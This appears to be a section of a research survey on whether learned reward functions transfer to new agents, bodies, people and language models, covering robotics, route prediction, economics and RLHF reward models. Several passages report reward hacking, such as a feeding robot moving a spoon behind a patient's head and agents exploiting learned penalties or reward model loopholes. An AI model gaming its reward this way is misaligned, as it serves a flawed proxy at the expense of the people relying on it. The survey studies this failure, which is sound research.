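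The feeding task shows how such a reward can arise. In nearly all the training trajectories, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. In simplified form, the true reward is −|d| and the learned reward is −d. The two rewards are identical in front of the mouth. But 20 cm behind it, the true reward is −20 and the learned reward is +20, so the robot moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

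In the reaching task, the robot folds its arm and spins. The learned reward correctly ranks a folded arm below a successful reach, but fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. A spinning arm moves much faster than anything in that data, so this small correlation outweighs everything else.

Unlike the half-cheetah's failure, these occurred even though the data included plenty of bad behaviour. Tien and colleagues generated their trajectories by adding varying amounts of randomness to a skilled agent, but the trajectories did not include the particular bad behaviour that the new agent discovered. Demonstrations of feeding would leave the same gap, since a competent carer never moves the spoon behind the patient's head.

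Removing inputs that didn't affect the true reward greatly improved results on the reaching task. It didn't help on the feeding task, because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward depends on. Random errors in the labels made behaviour much worse even when prediction accuracy stayed high. One reward with 99.5% accuracy trained worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.

Withholding information from the reward network also hurt performance. When the network could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded in only 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the network had full information. An agent that could not observe the food still succeeded in 99% of attempts when trained on the true reward, so the network needed to observe the food to learn the right reward even though the agent did not need to observe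 it to do the task.

Tien and colleagues tried to remedy this by penalising the new agent for behaviour unlike the training data. Performance got worse because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty as well.

A correct reward can also produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which agents could confuse getting the coin with running to the right, because the coin was always on the right during training. Moving such an agent to a level with the coin elsewhere would test its policy, not the reward. Training a new agent in the changed level is a better test of the reward, because the new agent would get no reward for running past the coin.

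### Stronger and longer-trained agents

A new agent can exploit an error in the learned reward only if it finds the error. Suppose one behaviour in a thousand has a falsely high learned reward. An agent that tries 100 behaviours and keeps the highest-scoring one has about a 10% chance of finding such a behaviour, while an agent that tries 10,000 is almost certain to find one. The reward may therefore seem to transfer when tested with the first agent, even though a test with the second would expose the error.

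Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt observed this effect in 2022 with hand-written rewards. According to McKinney and colleagues, more capable agents, such as those with larger networks, sometimes scored higher on the hand-written reward and lower on the true one. The rewards were deliberately flawed, so the experiments show that greater capability can make an existing error worse, but they don't measure how often learned rewards contain such errors.

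Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested PBRR, a method that learns a correction to a reward written by a person, in some of the same environments. In a traffic simulation, for example, the written reward is the average speed of the vehicles, and an agent trained on it blocks a slip road so that other cars can't join the motorway. PBRR uses simulated preferences to compare this agent's behaviour with a reference policy's. If the written reward ranks a pair of behaviours wrongly, PBRR favours lowering the reward for the worse one over raising it for the better one. It then trains an agent on the corrected reward and repeats the process.

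Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained newly initialised agents on the final rewards in three environments, with three random seeds. The agents controlled traffic, set pandemic restrictions or gave insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. All three rewards produced near-optimal behaviour when the new agents trained for as long as the original agents had during the repair. With longer training, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but eventually worsened in the insulin simulation.

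The good results may owe something to the written reward, which gives sensible scores even in many states that the comparisons never covered. In a simple grid world, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance when it started from a randomly initialised network instead. The method also looks for errors where an agent optimising the current reward goes, which is where they do the most harm.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new agent for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible for someone who reuses the same algorithm, but it limits what one can claim about the reward. A more efficient algorithm might reach the harmful behaviour in fewer steps, and the user could not know when to stop without access to the true reward. Scoring the insulin agent's earlier and later policies with the repaired reward would help locate the fault. If the later policy scored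 higher, the longer training would have exposed an error in the reward.

A pass is therefore more informative when the agent is strong, but interpreting a failure still requires comparing the agent with one trained on the true reward.

### Learning from one body and training another

The disabled ant still had much the same body as the healthy one. A larger change would be to learn a reward from a person's hand and give it to a robot with a two-fingered gripper. *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, a 2026 overview, describes how, in such cases, the task may stay the same while the robot's shape, sensors, dynamics and actions change.

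Most transfer theory assumes that the source and target have the same states and actions, but agents with different bodies may share neither. A reward for bending a human finger, for example, can't be applied to a robot without fingers. The reward therefore has to depend on a description of the situation that applies to both bodies.

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) learns the description from videos of several bodies doing the same task. A neural network turns each video frame into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. To train the network, the method takes a frame from one video, finds its closest match in a second video, and then finds the closest match to that frame in the first. If the network has learned to recognise stages of the task, this search should end at the frame where it began, so the method penalises the network when it doesn't. Frames from the same stage of the task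 should therefore get similar embeddings, whatever body appears in them.

The reward measures how close the current image is to the end of the task:

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

φ(s) is the embedding of the current image, g is the average embedding of the last frames of all the videos, and κ adjusts the scale. The reward increases as the scene gets closer to completion. It depends only on the state, so nobody has to record the demonstrator's actions.

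Zakka and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional sweeping task, in which an agent pushes three pieces of debris into a target zone. They used four bodies: a short, a medium and a long stick, and a round gripper with two movable arms. The long stick could sweep all the debris at once and took 48 steps on average, while the gripper often had to move the pieces one at a time and took 111. There were 1,000 demonstrations for each body.

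In each of four experiments, the researchers learned a reward from demonstrations by three bodies and used it to train the fourth, with five random seeds. This is a stricter test than including the fourth body's demonstrations in the training data. The new agents learned faster with XIRL's reward than with rewards from three other methods, including a classifier that recognises finished tasks. In some cases they also learned faster than agents trained on the true reward, which is the fraction of debris in the zone and is given only at the end of an episode. XIRL's reward gives feedback throughout the task, so its speed advantage isn't evidence that it describes the goal better.

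Every experiment used the same sweeping task, and the reward formula assumes that the demonstrator wants the scene to look like the last frame. If the demonstrator also cared about sweeping gently or avoiding a fragile object, the reward couldn't directly represent that. Success with an unseen body shows that the reward captures the finished state in a form another body can use, but the test can't detect other preferences the demonstrator may have.

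### What the bodies have to share

The two bodies can move differently, but they need to pass through some recognisably similar stages on the way to the goal. Zakka and colleagues give the example of putting five pens into a cup. A person may scoop up all five at once, while a two-fingered gripper may need to carry them one by one. Both start with pens on the table and end with pens in the cup. A reward for progress towards a full cup would therefore suit both, whereas a reward for lifting all five pens at once would be useless to the gripper.

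Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, found that XIRL's approach performs badly when some of the demonstrations are poor. A failed attempt may lack the stages that would match it to a successful one. Its last frame also doesn't show the finished task, which makes the average of the last frames an unreliable goal.

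Their alternatives use human judgements about which videos are better. In the simplest, a person compares whole videos, including videos of different bodies, and a network uses the Bradley–Terry model to learn a reward from these comparisons. This method doesn't need to match frames, because the person judges all the bodies by the same standard. Another method learns the embedding from rankings of three videos, then measures the distance to a goal as XIRL does, but it needs known examples of the finished task. A third sorts the videos into groups of similar quality and matches frames only within each group.

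Mattson and colleagues report that methods of this kind often produced rewards that transferred to a new body, but these methods still did worse than those trained only on good demonstrations. XIRL's success in the sweeping experiments therefore depended on the quality of the demonstrations as well as on the method.

Even a perfect shared description doesn't guarantee that the same reward suits both bodies. Lifting a heavy box may be exhausting for a person and easy for a robot. If the person's reward includes a penalty for effort, the robot's designer has to decide whether to keep that penalty, adapt it to the robot's energy use or drop it. The demonstrations can't settle this, because the question is what the robot should do, not what the person was optimising.

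### From human videos to physical robots

Zakka and colleagues also learned a reward from real videos of people pushing objects and used it to train a simulated robot arm. The arm learned faster with this reward than with the task's own sparse reward or with an earlier method that needed people to pair human and robot frames. They did not train a policy on a physical robot.

*GenFlowRL* (2025) comes closer to a physical test. Its reward depends on how the object moves in the video, not on the hand moving it, so a person and a robot that move a cup along the same path should receive similar scores. For each of four tasks, including pouring and folding, the researchers recorded five demonstrations by a human hand. They then had a real robot arm perform prepared movements that followed the human motion, and the reward rose steadily during the movements.

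This shows that the reward tracks progress when a robot does the task correctly, which is necessary but far from sufficient. The learned rewards in the feeding and reaching studies also scored successful behaviour well, but they failed because they scored other behaviour even higher. This test could not reveal whether this reward has the same weakness, because the arm followed prepared movements rather than searching for high scores.

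Some recent work avoids the problem by not learning a reward. *Trajectory Conditioned Cross-embodiment Skill Transfer* (2025) criticises earlier methods for relying on reinforcement learning or on paired human and robot data. Its method tracks the motion in a human video, generates a video of a robot making the corresponding motion and converts that video into actions. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* lists approaches to moving skills between bodies, including shared action spaces, edited images and predictions of how objects will move. These methods may be easier to use on a physical robot, but they provide no reward to re-optimise when the demonstrated motion no longer works.

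## Rewards inferred from people and tested on new situations

Researchers can't look up a person's true reward as they can in a simulation, so they can't compute the regret of a reward inferred from people. They can still test whether the inferred reward predicts what people do next, or whether advice based on it serves them well. Most studies test only prediction, which needs no data beyond more records of behaviour.

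### New samples and new situations

Suppose a researcher has a year of taxi trips from one city. She fits a reward to the trips on odd dates and uses it to predict the trips on even dates, a *held-out sample*. Those trips are new, but the roads, drivers and traffic are the same. Good predictions show that the reward did more than fit the quirks of the odd-date trips. But a table of the most common route between each pair of districts might predict just as well, so good predictions don't show that she needed a reward.

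If the main bridge then closes, the situation has changed, as it did when someone locked the delivery robot's corridor. Predicting what the drivers do in the weeks after the closure is a transfer test, and the predictions will hold up only if the reward's weights on time, tolls and turns roughly match the drivers' own. Most studies of people fall between these two cases.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

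In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tracked 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh by GPS for 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the road network as a decision process with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, such as miles of interstate, miles of single-lane road and the number of hard left turns. After discarding trips that were too short, too noisy or went in circles, they fitted the weights to 20% of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403 trips.

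For each test trip, the model predicted the route from the start and destination. On average, its prediction shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, and 53.0% of predictions matched at least 90% of the distance. A simpler model that always picked the fastest route scored 72.4% and 43.1%.

The destination differed from trip to trip, and each destination makes a slightly different decision problem. Ziebart and colleagues assumed the same weights for every destination, so the model had to optimise one reward for many goals. Everything else stayed the same, including the city, the drivers and the 12-week period.

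A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, compares the inferred reward with models that copy past behaviour. It uses the same drivers but trains on 80% of the trips. The copying models predict a driver's next turn from what drivers did at that spot before, given either the roads just travelled or the destination. The best copying model predicted 86.2% of 55,725 turns correctly, and the model using the learned reward predicted 93.2%. The gap was much wider on whole routes, where the learned-reward model matched 61.0% of routes almost completely, compared with 44.0% for the fastest-route model and 30.1% for the best copying model.

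Copying did badly because most combinations of junction and destination occur rarely or never in the data. Dividing the map into four million cells to describe destinations more precisely lowered the copying model's accuracy on turns to 59.3%, not far above the 46.4% for random guessing. A reward doesn't need a separate record for each destination. This is good evidence that inferring a reward helps when only the goal is new.

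The evidence about changed roads is weaker. The companion paper's reward included live reports of accidents, congestion and closures, so some test trips probably involved a blocked road. But the scores cover all trips together. A separate score for trips during closures would have been much closer to the locked-door test.

Ziebart and colleagues also argue that learning preferences for types of road, rather than particular roads, lets the model generalise to places a driver has never visited. They didn't test this in another city, and two details of their rewards would cause problems there. The companion paper's model gives each road segment its own reward term to stand for qualities missing from the map, and these terms don't apply to other roads. The first paper's model adds a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every segment, which discourages routes made of many short roads. The total penalty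 depends on how the mapmaker divides the streets, so the same street adds 7 seconds if it is drawn as five segments and 28 if it is drawn as twenty.

Scores of 53% and 61% are also hard to judge, because there is no agent trained on the true reward to show how high a score could be. The companion paper reports a survey in which 21 students chose among routes between places they knew, under six conditions such as rush hour and fresh snow. For the most familiar journey, no route got more than eight votes under any condition, and only six students chose the same route under all six. A single reward can't match every driver in a group, so even a perfect estimate of their average preferences would fail to predict many trips.

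### Google Maps and the value of a gate

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied the same idea to a road network with about 200 million states. They took trips from a two-week period and split them by date, with 110 million for training and 10 million for validation. They counted a prediction as accurate only if it matched the traveller's route exactly.

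Worldwide, the learned reward reached 49.6% accuracy for driving, compared with 42.8% for a hand-tuned reward that combined predicted travel time with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The researchers also compared several forms of reward in nine metropolitan areas. The learned rewards in the table all come from the algorithm that did best overall.

| Reward | Exact matches, driving | Exact matches, two-wheelers | Usable in a new region |
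|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time | 40.3% | 45.1% | yes |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% | yes |
| Neural network using road features | 46.3% | 50.0% | yes |
| One parameter per link in the network | 49.3% | 54.1% | no |
| Neural network and link parameters | 50.3% | 55.6% | in part |

For driving, the best reward scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the hand-tuned one. The neural network alone scored 3.5 points higher, so more than half of the improvement depended on parameters for individual road links. Those parameters could not be used in a new region.

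Some link parameters compensate for errors in the map instead of describing drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so the algorithm gave it a large bonus. The bonus improves the predictions, but if someone corrected the map and kept the bonus, the model would overrate the road, which might attract traffic that belongs elsewhere.

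Barnes and colleagues came closest to a transfer test when they tested the reward learned in each region on the others. Accuracy fell, which they attribute to local preferences. They may be right, but accuracy could also fall if drivers everywhere wanted the same things and the same features affected driving differently in different places. An unpaved road may be a minor nuisance in one country and impassable after rain in another, so a reward that uses only the label "unpaved" would need a different weight in each country.

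The trips also came from people using the app for navigation. Some were presumably following its suggestions, so their routes may partly reflect Google's earlier reward. Following a suggestion is also weak evidence that it was the best one. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* cites the difficulty of judging recommendations as its reason for testing predictions instead.

### Predicting a subsidy before anyone receives it

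Economists have long inferred objectives from choices, which they call *structural estimation*. They call rewards *payoffs* and predictions about changed conditions *counterfactuals*. They often want to predict the effect of a policy that doesn't exist yet, so testing predictions on held-out behaviour under existing policies is of limited use to them.

Mexico's PROGRESA programme, which paid poor families to keep their children in school, allowed an unusually good test because it began with a randomised trial. In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, Wolpin and Todd (2006) modelled how parents decide whether to send a child to school and whether to have another child. They fitted the model without any data from after the programme began, using the control group and the treatment group's records from before the trial, according to an earlier version, *Using a Social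 Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model of Child Schooling and Fertility* (2002). No family in the data had received the subsidy. They then predicted the subsidy's effects and compared their predictions with the differences the trial had found.

Data from families without a school subsidy can predict how families would respond to one, because a child who goes to school gives up a wage, and wages vary from place to place. Suppose a family has an income of 300 and a child who could earn 100. With a subsidy of 30 for attending school, the family has 330 if the child goes to school and 400 if the child works. An unsubsidised family with an income of 330, whose child could earn 70, faces the same choice. If the two families have similar preferences, and if parents treat subsidy money like any other money, the second family's choice predicts how the first will respond to the subsidy.

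Either assumption could have been wrong. For example, parents might have taken the subsidy as a sign that the government thought schooling important, and responded more strongly than they would have to the money alone. Wolpin and Todd report that the predicted effects "track the experimental results", which is a looser standard than a stated margin of error. Unlike either route study, though, theirs tested its predictions against a real change of situation, whose effect a randomised trial measured independently of the model.

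They then used the model to evaluate policies that nobody had tried, and found a different payment schedule that would raise average schooling further at a similar cost. The trial supports this prediction only indirectly, because it tested how families respond to one set of payments, and the prediction relies on the model for how they would respond to another.

### Predictions that don't need the right payoffs

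A prediction of this kind can succeed even if the payoffs are wrong. In *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Scott, Souza-Rodrigues and Kalouptsidi (2016) point out that the data sometimes determine behaviour under changed conditions even when they don't determine the payoffs, and they give necessary and sufficient conditions for this.

In the two-room example, two different rewards produce the same behavior. The true reward gives points for time spent in the right-hand room, while the advantage reward only subtracts 9 points for going left. Under either one, the agent goes left about once in 8,100 attempts.

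Now suppose that the agent gets 2 extra points for going left. Under the true reward, left is then worth 2 and right is worth 9. Under the advantage reward, left is worth −7 and right is worth 0. The gap is 7 in both cases, so an analyst using either reward would correctly predict that the agent goes left about once in 1,100 attempts.

Suppose instead that someone halves any penalty the agent receives for going left. Under the true reward, going left itself carries no penalty, so the agent's behavior doesn't change. Under the advantage reward, the penalty drops from 9 to 4.5, and the agent goes left about once in 91 attempts. The two rewards now predict different behavior, and no amount of data from the original situation can show which prediction is correct.

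A fixed bonus adds the same amount to every reward function that fits the data, so these functions still differ only by shaping that doesn't change which behavior is best. If the penalty for one action is halved, the difference between them is no longer shaping, as also happened when the rooms were swapped.

If parents value each unit of money equally, a school subsidy works like the fixed payment. The analyst needs to know how much parents value money relative to schooling, which the analyst can estimate from differences in children's wages, but doesn't need to know everything else they care about. The PROGRESA result is therefore better evidence that the model correctly described how families respond to money than that it recovered everything they value.

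The published version, *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021), extends the analysis to changes that don't simply add a payment, and to changes in the available choices. It covers firms that enter and leave a market and farmers who decide how to use their land. In both applications, the data determine some predictions but not others. An analyst can therefore check in advance whether a prediction depends on anything the data don't determine.

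Where it does, the data may still narrow the answer. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, shows how to calculate the set of answers that fit the data and the analyst's assumptions. For a single quantity, this set is an interval. In the two-room example, suppose the analyst knows only that the direct cost of going left is between 0 and 9. After the cost is halved, the gap between the actions must lie between 4.5 and 9, so the agent goes left between once in 8,100 attempts and once in 91.

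### Altruism in a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to infer how altruistic different cultural groups are, which is harder to measure than travel time or school fees. They argue that an AI system could learn a community's values by observing it, much as a child does.

In one study, 300 people, some white and some Latino, played an online cooking game. Each player could give ingredients to a disadvantaged player in another kitchen, but would then make less soup. Latino participants helped more on average. The researchers then used IRL to learn one reward from each group's behaviour, and the agent with the Latino group's reward also helped more than the agent with the white group's reward.

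The preprint *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) tests whether the learned values generalise by putting the agents in six new layouts. But it scores the outcome with the learned reward itself and reports no human play in those layouts. The test therefore shows that a reward which favours helping in one kitchen also favours it in others, but not whether it predicts what either group would do there. The researchers could have found that out by asking some of the same people to play the new layouts.

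In this study, a "value" is only a learned reward, fitted to a group's average behaviour, under which helping is worth a certain amount of soup. Two groups' rewards may differ because one group cares more about other people, or because the groups had different beliefs about the other player. Someone who thinks the other cook is struggling may help, while an equally generous person who thinks the cook is managing may not. If the learning algorithm treats everyone as having judged the situation the same way, it will infer that the second person is less altruistic, and an agent with that reward will help less even when the need is obvious.

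The University of Washington (2025), where much of the team works, presents the result as a proof of concept and says it needs testing with more cultural groups, competing values and more complicated problems. Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, suggests a company could use the approach to tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it there. The evidence is far from supporting that. Members of a culture also disagree, and a reward fitted to their average may describe few of them.

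### When a mistake looks like a preference

The problem with beliefs in the cooking game is an example of *misspecification*, which means that the learner has the wrong model of how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. Suppose a taxi driver can cross a bridge and arrive in 18 minutes, or take the ring road and arrive in 22. The driver only wants to arrive quickly, but remembers the worst queues on the bridge and expects that route to take 25 minutes, so always takes the ring road.

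A learner that assumes the driver knows the real times attributes the 4 minutes lost on every trip to a dislike of the bridge. It infers a reward in which avoiding the bridge is worth more than 4 minutes, say 5. This reward correctly predicts every held-out trip in the city.

A navigation app then uses the reward in a second city, where crossing a bridge saves 3 minutes. The app adds a 5-minute penalty to the bridge and sends the driver on the slower route, because the learner mistook the driver's wrong belief about one bridge for a general dislike of bridges.

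If the driver exaggerates queues in the second city too, the learned reward will also predict the driver's choices there. It would pass a transfer test based on prediction, but advice based on it would still be bad. If the driver really is afraid of bridges, the advice is good. The records are identical in all these cases, because behaviour alone can't in general separate what a person wants from how the person plans.

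*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a similar case, in which a short-sighted person in a small grid walks to a nearby reward because another one is too far away to notice. A learner that assumes approximate rationality infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the near one. The paper also compares several kinds of irrationality in randomly generated problems and a driving simulation. When the learner had the correct model of the irrationality, irrational behaviour sometimes made the reward easier to infer. Assuming the usual Boltzmann-rational model instead worsened the inference by much more than the difference between one kind of irrationality and another.

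If the learner is wrong only about β, the demonstrator's consistency, the error is harmless because the learner still recovers the right reward multiplied by a constant. Errors about travel times or the discount factor do matter. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* aims to state exactly which errors each standard model of the demonstrator can tolerate, giving necessary and sufficient conditions.

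In their follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine how large the resulting errors can be. They consider both small disturbances of the observed behaviour and wrong parameters in the model, and conclude that even mild misspecification can cause large errors in the reward.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. They check the theory in control tasks with simulated and human data.

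A choice between two routes shows how a small bias can have such different effects. For an entropy-regularised driver with β = 1 who takes the first route with probability p, the inferred gap in value between the routes is

gap = log(p / (1 − p))

If p is 99%, the inferred gap is 4.6, and if p is 99.9%, it is 6.9. A bias that affects fewer than one trip in a hundred thus increases the gap by half, and the gap grows without limit as p approaches 100%. The same shift from 50% to 50.9% changes the gap by only 0.04. Small biases therefore distort the inferred gap most when people almost always do the same thing and least when they are nearly indifferent.

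Where the linear bound holds, it makes improving models of human behaviour worthwhile. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this can be done by adding known biases to the model by hand or by learning the model from data. Held-out accuracy may not help much in choosing between models. Barnes and colleagues fitted their best form of reward with three models of how drivers plan. In the first, drivers weigh every possible path. In the second, they compare only the best path available after each turn. In the third, they consider all the paths for the next ten steps and then follow the best one. For driving, the three models predicted 50.1%, 49.9% and 50.3% of routes exactly. The third did best, and the researchers suggest that people may plan in this mixed way, but the differences are so small that the same trips could support quite different accounts of what drivers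 are thinking.

A changed situation can reveal more if the researcher chooses one in which the explanations predict different behavior. In the bridge example, the app could show the driver the live crossing time. A driver who avoided the bridge only because they overestimated the queue should start to use it, while one who is afraid of the bridge should stay on the ring road.

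## Reward models that train other language models

Training language models is probably the most common use of learned rewards today. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes several answers to each prompt, and a judge (a person, or often another language model) picks the better of two answers. A *reward model*, usually a copy of a language model that outputs a number instead of text, then learns to give the preferred answers higher scores.

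The fit uses the Bradley–Terry formula again, with answers in place of clips of behaviour. For each comparison, training tries to minimise

loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected answer) − r(preferred answer)))

The loss is about 0.05 when the preferred answer scores 3 points higher than the other answer, and about 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change any of the losses, so even unlimited comparisons leave one constant per prompt undetermined. This is harmless because the language model only selects among answers to the prompt it is given.

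A developer can use the finished reward model in two ways. In *best-of-N* selection, the language model writes N answers and the user receives the one with the highest reward. The language model itself doesn't change. In RLHF training, often with PPO, it learns to maximise

average reward − λ · KL

The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of its answers have moved from where they started, and λ sets the penalty for moving.

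Inferring a reward from demonstrations requires a model of how the demonstrator plans, but inferring one from comparisons requires only a model of the judge's errors, because the judge chooses between finished answers.

The dynamics don't change either, because adding a word to a text gives the same longer text whichever model adds it. The failure in the swapped rooms therefore can't occur here. A reward model fails to transfer when it has to score prompts or answers unlike those the judge compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines a reward model's *generalisation gap* as the difference between how well it predicts preferences on its training data and on answers from the language model trained with it. Training widens the gap if the language model starts using lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the comparisons. Switching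 to a different language model (a new agent) produces unfamiliar answers, and switching to a new subject or language (new inputs) makes the prompts unfamiliar too.

### Good at selecting, bad at training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The best reward model tested averaged 84.1%.

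They then used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Across seven sets of tasks, the quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores, so benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model selects answers.

It was a much worse guide for training. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with PPO on 17 reward models and scored the results on nine tasks. The model averaged 54.1 before this training. The table groups the reward models by the language model they started from and the comparisons they learned from. Tulu and Skywork are two collections of comparisons. (The last two columns use different tasks, so only scores within a column are comparable.)

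| Reward model started from | Comparisons | Number | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 8B | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu 8B | Tulu, with preferences reversed | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

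Very low accuracy is a warning sign, since the least accurate reward model, at 6.1%, lowered the language model's score by 16 points. But among the nine in the top row, a 19-point range in accuracy made almost no difference to training, and the highest PPO score came from the reward model with the second-lowest accuracy. The three reward models that started from Llama were the most accurate of all 17 and the best at selecting answers, yet they trained worse language models than any other reward model fitted to correctly labelled comparisons. The most accurate one improved the language model by only 0.4 points.

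One of the Llama reward models learned from the Tulu collection alone, with the same training settings as two in the top row, and led to a score of 56.4, against 59.5 and 60.3 for the other two. Only the network that learned the reward was different, so the comparisons can't explain the gap. The two Skywork rows isolate another cause, a change of inputs. Those reward models started from Tulu but learned from different prompts than the ones PPO used, and led to scores about 2 to 3 points lower.

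Malik and colleagues say that the reward model and the trained model should share a lineage, but Llama 8B Instruct and Tulu 8B are already closely related. Both come from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B Base, and differ only in the later training that turned it into an assistant. The experiment left out reward models with a different *tokenizer*, the component that splits text into pieces, because they are difficult to use in PPO. It therefore shows a loss between models that share a pretrained base, but doesn't measure what happens between models pretrained separately.

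Selection may work where training fails because it is a weaker search. Choosing the best of 16 answers can make any given answer at most 16 times as likely as before. PPO has no such limit, so it can turn an answer that the original model would almost never give into its usual one, and a false high score for such an answer matters much more. Another possible reason is style. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from related models, so a Llama reward model may push Tulu towards a style that doesn't suit it. A third possibility is that the reward is hard to learn from. Malik and colleagues cite work showing that training also depends on how widely a reward model's scores vary across a model's answers, which accuracy doesn't measure.

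One could separate these explanations by using the Llama reward to score both the poorly trained model and a well-trained one, as Tien and colleagues did with robots. If the poorly trained model scored higher, that would show that the reward is at fault.

The Allen Institute for AI ran these tests of its own benchmark on its own Tulu models, using only three Llama reward models and training only one language model. However, lowering λ did not close the gap, and other benchmarks showed the same pattern. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the best reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the reward model.

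### New subjects and new requests

A reward model's accuracy in a subject depends partly on the comparisons it was trained on and partly on the network it started from. When Malik and colleagues started from Tulu, training on the Tulu comparisons gave 74.3% accuracy on factual questions, and training on the Skywork comparisons gave 62.9%. The Skywork comparisons gave better results on recognising answers that stay on topic, at 93.7% against 71.3%. So a reward model that works well in one subject can be mediocre in another, even when the starting network is the same.

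In mathematics, the starting network mattered more. A reward model that started from Qwen 2.5 7B, which is strong at mathematics, reached 71.6%, more than any reward model in the same study that started from a network with 70 billion parameters. This makes it hard to say what transferred. A reward model may judge proofs well because it learned from the comparisons to distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect, or because the starting network could already do so and the comparisons only trained it to score correct reasoning higher.

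People also want answers in different styles. *RMGAP* (2026) tests this with sets of four answers in different styles, and pairs each answer with a prompt that asks for its style. In one set, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery matches a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one matches a request for a talk to teenagers. Each request also comes in paraphrased versions. Four reward models had average scores between 64.7% and 70.0%.

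All four also appear in RewardBench 2, but in a different order. The leader there, a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 68.0% on RMGAP, below a Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B that it had beaten by almost six points on RewardBench 2. The two benchmarks score answers differently, so the percentages aren't comparable, but the change of order suggests that recognising a correct answer and recognising a requested style are partly separate skills. RMGAP changes only the inputs, and its prompts, written by language models, may be more explicit about style than real users are.

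*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports a more favourable result for new inputs. It uses Reddit-style prompts to train a guide that steers a language model's choice of words. The guide then did better than rival methods on two other sets of prompts, one of them full of malicious requests. However, the guide is not itself a reward model, and the scores came from another reward model, so the result shows agreement between two learned rewards.

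### Reusing a reward in another language

Human ratings are expensive, and most of them are in English. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model fitted to ratings in one language could train a model to write in another. The main task in these Google DeepMind tests was summarising documents in six languages, including English, Turkish and Vietnamese. Both the reward models and the models they trained started from mT5-XL, a 3.7-billion-parameter language model pretrained on many languages, so the tests varied the language while keeping the same underlying network.

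Wu and colleagues found that reward models trained on ratings in one language improved a language model's answers in another. They measured how often a judge preferred the new answers to the old ones, so 50% means no improvement. With best-of-N selection and a larger language model as the judge, the average over all 30 pairs of different languages was 58.8%. Translating the ratings by machine and training a new reward model in the target language gave 57.5%. Human judges checked some of the pairs and, in the best case, preferred the new answers more than 70% of the time. Reward models trained on English ratings usually transferred well.

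In some cases, a reward model trained on ratings in another language did better than one trained on ratings in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that the language mismatch makes the reward model harder to exploit. If a reward model learns from Spanish ratings that happen to favour summaries with a certain Spanish word, a model writing in Spanish can raise its score by using that word everywhere. A reward model trained on English ratings may instead overvalue some English word, which a model writing in Spanish will rarely use.

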